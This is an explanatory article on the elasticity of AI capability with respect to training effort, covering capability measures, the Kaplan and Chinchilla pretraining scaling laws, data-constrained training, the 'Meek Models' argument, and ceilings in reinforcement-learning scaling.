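# How AI capability responds to training effort: estimates of the elasticity, and whether it falls or rises with scale

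## What the elasticity measures and why its size depends on the capability scale

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by one percent. If one percent more fertiliser raises a farm's harvest by 0.3 percent, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertiliser is 0.3. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed this measure from economics to describe how much more capable a model becomes as its developer puts more into training it. The elasticity matters for forecasts of what the next generation of models will be able to do, and for the debate over whether AI systems that help with AI research could make progress speed up.

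Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the standard definition. For an output Y and an input X, with all other inputs held fixed, the elasticity is

ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y)

The expression on the right is the extra output per extra unit of input, rescaled by the current levels of both. The middle expression is the slope of Y against X on a log-log plot, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Two measurements give a rough estimate. If ten times the input doubles the output, the elasticity over that step is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30.

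Multiplying the output by a constant does not change the elasticity, so it is the same whether a researcher records time in minutes or hours. Adding a constant to the output or raising it to a power does change the elasticity, and these two operations cause most of the difficulty in applying it to AI capability.

### What counts as training effort

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is the easiest input for researchers to count. Another input is data, meaning the text, code and other material the model learns from. Some of the compute now goes into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. An estimate that leaves out this stage can differ a lot from one that includes it.

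Better methods also raise capability without extra compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version of this measure, based on training time, and report that the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

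Research labour affects capability indirectly. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, researchers, the compute they use for experiments, and AI systems together improve algorithmic efficiency, which then raises capability along with training compute and data. An elasticity with respect to research labour therefore covers a longer chain of causes than one with respect to training compute, so the two numbers are not comparable.

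The condition "with all other inputs held fixed" is hard to meet in practice. A developer that trains a model with ten times as much compute as last year's will usually also have more data and newer methods. Plotting the two models' capability against compute alone attributes the whole improvement to compute.

### Four measures of capability

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the resulting model's average error in predicting text or code it has not seen. Lower is better, so the elasticity of loss with respect to effort is negative. Researchers usually fit the loss with a curve that flattens towards a floor, the irreducible loss, which no amount of effort removes. The loss above the floor is called reducible loss. Subtracting the floor makes a large difference to the elasticity.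 For example, if a model has a fitted floor of 1.7 and ten times the compute lowers its loss from 2.1 to 1.9, reducible loss halves, which is an elasticity of −0.30, while total loss falls by less than a tenth, which is an elasticity of −0.04.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions on a fixed test that a model answers correctly. It cannot exceed 100 percent, and errors in the test can lower the practical ceiling. On multiple-choice tests with four options, it starts near 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.

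The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single score so that it does not run out when any one test becomes too easy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and look for the values that best reproduce the observed scores under the rule

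expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-curve. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score climbs around that point. The paper fitted the rule to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The zero and the size of the unit have to be chosen because the fit doesn't determine them. Predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and fixed that test's slope at one. The published index (ECI) uses the same kind of S-curve but sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, an ECI value means nothing by itself, but differences between models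 are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum.

Time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, written at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 software and research tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. They ran each model about eight times per task and fitted an S-curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. It was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

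Unlike ECI, time horizon has a natural zero and a natural unit. Some of the choices behind it, such as the success threshold, also have little effect on an elasticity. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days compared with every 207 for 50 percent horizons. Multiplying the horizon by a constant doesn't change its elasticity. The choice of human reference group is more worrying. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio changes systematically with task length, a different reference group would give a different elasticity.

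ECI and time horizon are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. Converting time horizon to ECI therefore roughly amounts to taking a logarithm, and converting back undoes it.

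### Three curves and their elasticities

In a power law, Y = kXᵃ, the elasticity is the exponent a at every scale. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the input always doubles the output.

A logarithmic curve has the form Y = b + k log X. Every tenfold increase in X adds the same amount to Y, which is a smaller share of Y each time. With natural logarithms, the elasticity is k/Y, which falls as Y rises.

Benchmark accuracy typically follows an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. If p is the accuracy and s the steepness of the curve, the elasticity is s(1 − p). Far below the midpoint, p is close to zero and the elasticity is nearly constant at s, so this part of the curve is hard to distinguish from a power law. At 50 percent accuracy, the elasticity is half of s. Near the ceiling it approaches zero, because a model that answers almost every question correctly has almost no room to improve on that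 test. Epoch AI similarly notes that when a benchmark score is close to 0 or 100 percent, a wide range of ECI values corresponds to nearly the same score.

### One set of results, many elasticities

Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 ECI points, a round figure close to one economists have estimated by comparing released models. A model that starts at 135 would then reach 150 after one tenfold increase and 165 after two. In Epoch AI's data, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash of December 2024 scores about 135, GPT-5 scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 scores about 162. These models differ in much more than compute, so they serve only as reference points on the scale.

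With the ECI score itself as the measure of capability, the elasticity is log(150/135) / log 10 = 0.046 over the first step and log(165/150) / log 10 = 0.041 over the second, so returns look tiny and shrinking.

Capability can also be measured as the exponential of the score, exp(ECI). Adding 15 points then multiplies capability by about 3.3 million, wherever on the scale the step begins, so the elasticity is 15 / ln 10, or 6.5, for both steps. Cunningham and colleagues use this measure in their calculations and note that the size of the elasticity depends on the choice of measure. The benchmark data don't rule out calling GPT-5 3.3 million times as capable as a model scoring 135, though people wouldn't ordinarily describe it that way.

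Other measures give other answers. The table applies several of them to the same two steps.

| Capability measured as | 135 to 150 | 150 to 165 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 0.046 | 0.041 | falls |
| The same score on the original scale of Ho and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.09 | falls |
| Exponential of that original score | 0.27 | 0.27 | constant |
| Time horizon, at one doubling per 5 ECI points | 0.90 | 0.90 | constant |
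| Exponential of ECI | 6.5 | 6.5 | constant |
| Expected accuracy on ARC-AGI | 0.85 | 0.13 | falls towards zero |
| Expected error rate on ARC-AGI | −0.51 | −1.2 | grows in size |

Two models anchor the index to the original scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so 15 ECI points correspond to about 0.63 of the original units. Moving the zero raises the elasticity from 0.046 to 0.12. Taking the exponential of the score removes this dependence on the zero, because adding a constant to the score multiplies its exponential by a constant, which cancels. The elasticity still depends on the size of the unit, which is purely a convention and accounts for the whole difference between 0.27 and 6.5.

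Measuring capability by time horizon avoids both problems, but the resulting elasticity is close to one. The estimate of 0.90 uses Epoch's rough rule of five points per doubling of the time horizon. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted between their score and the time horizon is slightly steeper and gives 1.01. Both estimates assume the same effect of compute, so a small uncertainty in the conversion is enough to change whether the elasticity is above or below one.

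For ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Those values imply an accuracy of roughly 10 percent at ECI 135, 72 percent at 150 and 98 percent at 165. Accuracy rises about sevenfold over the first step and by about a third over the second, while the error rate falls by about two thirds and then by more than nine tenths. Returns to training would therefore appear to shrink if measured by accuracy and grow if measured by error rate.

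Some findings do not depend on the scale's zero or unit. For example, either each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of ECI points or it doesn't, whichever zero and unit are chosen. Testing this is therefore more useful than asking whether the index's elasticity exceeds one. The result still depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape of S-curve, since a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others. Epoch AI is therefore right to say only that a ten-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

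The size of the elasticity also stops mattering when capability is only an intermediate step between two other quantities. If better algorithms raise capability, measured as exp(ECI), with an elasticity of 6.5, and capability raises research output with an elasticity of 0.10, then the elasticity of research output with respect to algorithms is the product, 0.65. If capability were measured as time horizon instead, the two elasticities would be 0.90 and 0.72, and their product would still be 0.65. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this invariance, so their odd-looking capability measure does no harm.

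### Three claims behind "increasing returns"

"Increasing returns" to AI training may mean that each extra unit of effort adds more capability than the last. The gain from one more unit is ∂Y/∂X, which equals εY/X. Under a power law, this gain rises with scale when the elasticity is above one and falls when it is below one. Suppose the first model in the worked example uses one unit of compute and has a time horizon of one hour. With an elasticity of 0.90, the horizon reaches 8 hours with 10 units and 64 hours with 100. The first increase adds 0.78 hours per extra unit and the second adds 0.62, so returns diminish in this sense even though each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by eight.

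A different claim is that the elasticity itself rises with scale. Economists measure this with the superelasticity, d log ε / d log X, which is the rate at which an elasticity changes as its input grows. It is zero for a power law and negative for a logarithmic curve with a positive output. If the elasticity climbed from 0.1 to 0.2 over four tenfold increases in compute, the superelasticity would be positive, but each extra unit of compute would still add less than the one before. The gain per extra unit is εY/X, and differentiating its logarithm with respect to log X shows that it rises only when the elasticity and the superelasticity add up to more than one.

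The third claim is that progress speeds up over time, meaning that the proportional growth rate of capability rises from year to year. This one cannot be read off the elasticity alone, because it also depends on how fast effort grows. Suppose effort grows at a steady proportional rate g, so that X = X₀exp(gt), and suppose capability follows a power law with elasticity ε. Then

Y = kX₀^ε × exp(εgt)

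and capability grows at the rate εg, which is constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, an elasticity of 0.5 would roughly double capability every year, and an elasticity of 2 would multiply it by 20 every year. Neither path accelerates. A high elasticity makes growth fast, and the growth stays steady for as long as effort grows steadily and the elasticity holds. Progress would speed up if effort began to grow faster, if the elasticity rose, or if more capable models fed back strongly enough into the research that improves them, a condition with its own formal threshold.

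With several inputs, the growth rate of output is the sum of the inputs' growth rates, each weighted by its elasticity. The sum of the elasticities gives the returns to scale, which describe how output responds when all inputs rise by the same percentage. If compute has an elasticity of 0.4 and data 0.3, doubling both multiplies output by 2 to the power 0.7, or about 1.6, so returns to scale are decreasing. They are constant when the sum is one and increasing when it is more than one. When output is measured on an invented index, returns to scale are a matter of convention, just as the elasticity is. Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experimental compute and AI labour into an index of research effort and assume constant returns for it. This assumption doesn't restrict their model, because any other value would be absorbed into the next step of the chain.

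### Fitted and sustained elasticities

Every estimate of the elasticity comes from some range of effort, such as training runs between two sizes. The slope over that range is a fitted elasticity. It counts as a sustained elasticity only if it still holds well beyond that range.

Almost any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes over a short enough range, so a good fit is weak evidence that the slope will stay the same beyond that range. On the ARC-AGI curve from the worked example, the elasticity of accuracy with respect to compute is about 1.2 at 10 percent accuracy. A power law with that exponent could fit data from models near that level very well, but it would predict an accuracy of about 170 percent at ten times the compute.

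## Controlled training runs: how pretraining loss responds to compute and data

Scaling-law experiments give the most tightly controlled estimates of the elasticity. Researchers choose one model design and one collection of text, then train many models from scratch. They vary N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and D, the number of tokens (the words and word fragments the model trains on). They measure the pretraining loss of each run and fit a curve that predicts loss from N and D. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND.

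Because the rest of the recipe stays the same, a difference in loss between two runs should come from size or data. The resulting elasticity is specific to one recipe and one kind of text. It is also hard to keep the recipe equally good at every size, and failing to do so helped cause the field's best-known disagreement.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in each input as long as the other inputs were not limiting it. The elasticity of total loss was −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute split optimally between the two. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5 percent, while halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as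 much compute. Kaplan and colleagues did not include a floor in these fits, although they note that loss must eventually flatten out.

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27. By this rule, ten times the compute should go into a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. In the years that followed, developers built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

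Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and reached a different answer. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways: from the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, from the best model size at each of nine fixed budgets, and from a formula fitted to all the final losses. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

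Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. It should shrink over the course of a run, and the earlier study had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result in its raw form, with an exponent for model size of about 0.85. (The 0.73 above includes a later correction for batch size.) Then they changed one thing at a time:

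- Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered the exponent to about 0.70.
- Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60.
- Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run brought it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size gave 0.50 to 0.52, even with a learning rate that never shrank.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar explanation mostly through algebra. The 2020 study had left out embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law over the 2020 study's range of model sizes and also left out embedding parameters, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

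These corrections affect the estimated elasticity of loss as well as the choice of model size. Porian and colleagues found that better warm-up and tuning lowered the loss considerably in small runs but only slightly in large ones. A study that omits them therefore gets needlessly high loss from its small models and overstates how much scale helps.

### The return to compute spent optimally

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

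L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from limited training data.

With compute fixed, one percent more parameters means about one percent fewer tokens. The change lowers the parameter penalty by α percent and raises the data penalty by β percent. At the best split these two effects cancel:

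αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion as compute grows, and halving the reducible loss means halving both. Halving the parameter penalty takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute has to rise by the product of those factors, 2^(1/α + 1/β). Writing κ for the compute exponent,

L − E = K × C^(−κ), where 1/κ = 1/α + 1/β, or κ = αβ/(α + β)

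The exponent for compute is smaller than the exponent for either input alone, because compute has to pay for both.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants by recovering 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitting the formula. They got α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82, compared with the original study's unrounded values of 0.339, 0.285 and 1.69.

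The compute exponent is therefore 0.155 under the original fit and 0.178 under the refit. Under the original fit, halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.4 times the tokens, or about 88 times the compute. Under the refit, it takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 49 times the compute. The refit is more reliable because it matches the recovered data better and implies the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implies about 70. One of the original authors has also confirmed that their fitting program stopped too early.

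Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses the same law to calculate the compute needed to reach a target loss L. That compute grows as (L − E)^(−1/κ), so each halving of the reducible loss, L − E, takes between 5.6 and 6.5 doublings of compute. If budgets don't grow that much, cheaper hardware and better algorithms have to make up the difference.

### What the floor does to the elasticity

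The elasticity of reducible loss with respect to compute is −κ at every scale. For total loss, it is −κ multiplied by the share of the loss that is reducible, (L − E)/L. That share shrinks as the loss approaches its floor, E. The table applies both fits to four compute budgets, each spent optimally.

| Training compute (operations) | Total loss, refit | Reducible loss, refit | Elasticity of total loss, refit | Total loss, original fit | Elasticity of total loss, original fit |
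|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.74 | −0.051 | 2.55 | −0.052 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.32 | −0.027 | 2.11 | −0.031 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.14 | −0.013 | 1.90 | −0.017 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.06 | −0.006 | 1.79 | −0.009 |

Under the refit, the elasticity of total loss shrinks almost ninefold across the table, while the elasticity of reducible loss stays at −0.178. Reducible loss responds more strongly to compute under the refit than under the other fit, but total loss responds more weakly because the refit's higher floor leaves less loss to remove. A steeper exponent therefore doesn't by itself mean that more compute will help more.

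The formula assumes a constant elasticity, so the constancy isn't evidence that returns hold up. A power law above a floor does fit the experimental runs well. Hoffmann and colleagues and Porian and colleagues both saw some bending in their curves on logarithmic axes, as a floor would produce, but the floor's height is uncertain, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it with a standard error of 0.03. That error hardly matters at 10²⁰ operations, where the reducible loss is 0.74. At 10²⁶, far beyond the runs used for the fit, it is about half the reducible loss that the formula predicts.

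The missing floor also explains why the 2020 compute elasticity looks so small next to later ones. A power law without a floor measures the average slope of total loss over the range of the runs. Pearce and Song fitted that form to losses simulated from the Chinchilla law and got −0.066 to −0.069, fairly close to the −0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for runs at a fixed batch size.

Diminishing returns are easy to miss on logarithmic axes, where a power law looks like steady progress. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay on the 2020 results, points out that the well-known charts also stretch each axis separately, so that every line runs from one corner to the opposite one. The apparent steepness is therefore uninformative. In the table, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.41, the second by 0.18 and the third by 0.08, and each increase requires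 a hundred times as much compute as the one before it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, also infers diminishing returns from the small exponents. It treats the law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

### When compute is plentiful and fresh text is not

The compute-optimal law assumes that fresh text grows with compute. Under the refit, four times the compute calls for about twice the tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3 percent. If a developer has U unique tokens and uses each once, a larger model reduces only the parameter penalty, so the loss cannot fall below E + B/U^β, however much compute the developer has. With a trillion tokens, that limit is 1.90 under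 the refit.

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text again. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe a widely used law, proposed in 2023 by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which the value of repeated text decays exponentially. After R extra passes through the data, or epochs, the effective amount of data is

D_eff = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − exp(−R/R\*))]

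where R\* is a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost in full, and the total can never exceed U(1 + R\*). The 2023 work also gave the field a rule of thumb that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. In runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. Model size made little difference to the number of epochs.

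Repeating text can also raise the loss. In the fit by Chai and Xiong, the extra loss compared with fresh text grows almost in proportion to the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. With half a billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss comes from a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Using more compute than that raises the loss, however it is divided between model size and epochs, so the elasticity with respect to compute falls to zero at that point and then changes sign. With a billion unique tokens, the best run has 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs and takes about 10¹⁹ operations, so doubling the unique text nearly quadruples the compute that can be used before the loss starts to rise.

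Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the exponential form but let its ceiling vary. They fit it to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on repeated text or on paraphrases written by another model. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants imply that repetition can add the equivalent of at most about 14 times the original text for a model of 30 million parameters, and about 4 times for one of 600 million. They extrapolate that the four-epoch rule suits only models of around 3 billion parameters trained near 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters.

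Qin and colleagues find that repeated tokens lose value as the data per parameter increase, while Chai and Xiong find that they gain value. The second result is better supported because it comes from measured loss curves. Qin and colleagues infer the value by working backwards from a fitted law, and where the loss curve is flat, a tiny error in the fit becomes a large error in the inferred amount of data. Their formula also can't represent a repeated run that ends up worse than a single pass, which happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check. Neither study's main fit includes models above 600 million parameters, so their advice for much larger ones is tentative.

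Both results depend on how the models are trained. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists several ways to spend surplus compute, including more epochs, larger models and changes to regularisation, meaning methods that stop a model from memorising its training text. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens. With a standard recipe, too many epochs or parameters made the loss rise, and the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75. When they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to as much as 30 times its usual level, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

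Those limits are extrapolations, but much of the gain appeared in models that Kim and colleagues actually trained. Their best group of five models matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times the text. They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that loss fell with data at nearly the same rate under every recipe, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. Better methods made each token worth more by a roughly constant factor but barely changed the elasticity with respect to data. This finding is preliminary because they tested each recipe with only four amounts of data.

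The data exponent varies considerably between studies. It is 0.37 in the Chinchilla refit and 0.44 in the fit by Qin and colleagues. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data would take about 19 times as much text at the exponent Kim and colleagues found, 6.7 times at the refit's exponent and 4.9 times at the one from Qin and colleagues. The studies used different text, training methods and estimates of the loss floor, any of which can change the exponent.

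### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that shrinking returns to compute will eventually leave big spenders with little advantage. They compare two developers that each start with $1,000 of training compute, about 10²⁰ operations. The "meek" developer spends the same amount every year, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware becomes 1.4 times as cost-effective and algorithms become 2.8 times as compute-efficient for both developers. They model loss with the original Chinchilla fit, L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

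The rich developer's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then narrows to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the rich developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek one. Some assumptions affect the timing more than the outcome. For example, with the 0.057 exponent from the 2020 study, the advantage peaks after nine or ten years.

The convergence depends as much on shared progress in hardware and algorithms as on the shape of the curve. Without that progress, the meek developer would stay at its starting loss, and the gap would widen until the rich developer reached the floor. The convergence also depends on measuring the gap as a difference rather than a ratio. After ten years the meek model's reducible loss is about seven times the rich model's, and that ratio keeps growing as long as the difference in spending grows. So whether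 the meek developer catches up depends on whether small differences in loss near the floor matter.

Gundlach and colleagues state as their main premise that both models learn to predict the next token of the same, fixed distribution of text. There is some theoretical support for tying the scaling law to the text in this way. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent, without free parameters, from two properties of a text collection: how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia text followed the predicted power law.

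If the text determines the exponent, different training material can change both the exponent and the floor. A developer with a large budget can change what its model has to learn by using reinforcement learning or generating new data. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model holds in those cases. Developers now spend some of their training compute on reinforcement learning, so the argument covers only part of what large budgets buy. Within pretraining, a shortage of fresh text would favor developers with small budgets, because those with large budgets would gain less from extra compute than the formula predicts.

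The other premise is that loss is a fair proxy for capability, and the data-limited experiments support a weak version of it. Qin and colleagues found that benchmark results followed a single curve when plotted against loss, whether a model had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. Kim and colleagues chose their best training recipes by loss before running any benchmarks, and the models with lower loss made fewer errors. These results show that lower loss goes with better performance in small models, but not that a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do.

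Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a small gap in loss always means a small gap in capability. Only a small fraction of tokens may depend on a skill such as arithmetic, so a model can acquire the skill while barely lowering its average loss across all text. In competitive settings, a small edge may also decide who wins. When they convert loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap between models still opens and then closes, but the better model's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

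The paper also calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, measured with natural logarithms. That gives 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 after ten years. Gundlach and colleagues present the increase as a sign of convergence, but 30 tokens is roughly a sentence or two, so the models would still be easy to tell apart by this measure.

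Their evidence from released models is mixed. Among models whose usage price fell within a fixed range, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, moved closer to the best score overall. But the cost of running a model can fall for reasons unrelated to returns on training compute. To compare models by training budget, they had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute, and the gap in scores seemed to stay constant or widen.

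## Controlled runs of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Pretraining uses existing text, while in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training material by attempting each problem many times, and a program checks the answers.

Pretraining loss cannot reflect what reinforcement learning adds, because developers measure it on the base model before reinforcement learning begins. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling study, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on this second stage of training. Loss also misses the benefit of longer reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI accepts that such reasoning does not lower the loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

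### A curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the main controlled study, by researchers at Meta and several universities. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of them 16 times. They measured capability by the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generated answers and the other 16 updated the model.

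They fitted the pass rate R at compute C with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law approaching a ceiling, the usual form for pretraining, gave a much worse estimate from the same data: 1.0, or 0.74 when the fit left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours.

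Khatri and colleagues then varied the training recipe to see which choices raise the ceiling and which only help a run reach it sooner. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the rule that turns rewards into parameter updates also raised it substantially. Larger batches and a higher limit on answer length slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong setting. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

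Other choices mostly affected speed. For example, sending updated parameters immediately to the chips that generate answers reduced idle time but barely changed the ceiling. How much a choice affects the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues started from their finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions ended near the same ceiling, even those without the higher precision or the new update rule. Ceilings varied by up to 0.015 across three repeat runs, so differences that small mean little.

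### Why the early part looks like rising returns

Let s be the share of the total gain that a run has achieved, so that s = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B). The gain, R − R₀, follows the same kind of S-curve as benchmark accuracy, so its elasticity has the same form:

elasticity of the gain = B(1 − s)

It falls from B at the start towards zero at the ceiling. The elasticity of the pass rate itself behaves differently, because the pass rate includes the R₀ that the model had before the run began:

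elasticity of the pass rate = B(1 − s) × (R − R₀)/R

At the start, the gain is a tiny part of the pass rate, so this elasticity is close to zero. It rises as the gain grows, then falls back towards zero as the pass rate nears its ceiling. The table shows an invented run that starts at a pass rate of 25 percent and has a ceiling of 65 percent. Its B is 2, close to the 2.01 that Khatri and colleagues fitted for their finished recipe.

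| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Pass rate | Elasticity of the gain | Elasticity of the pass rate | Points added by the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 25.6% | 1.97 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 1/4 | 27.4% | 1.88 | 0.16 | 5.6 |
| 1/2 | 33.0% | 1.60 | 0.39 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 45.0% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 57.0% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 62.6% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 64.4% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

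A researcher who stopped at half the midpoint would see the elasticity of the pass rate climb from 0.05 to 0.39 and each doubling add more than the one before, so returns would seem to be rising. Extending the last slope as a power law would predict a pass rate of 97 percent at eight times the midpoint, but the true figure is 64 percent.

The return per extra GPU-hour stops rising even earlier. It rises only while the gain's elasticity and its superelasticity, −Bs, add up to more than one. With B at 2, it stops rising once the run has made a quarter of its total gain.

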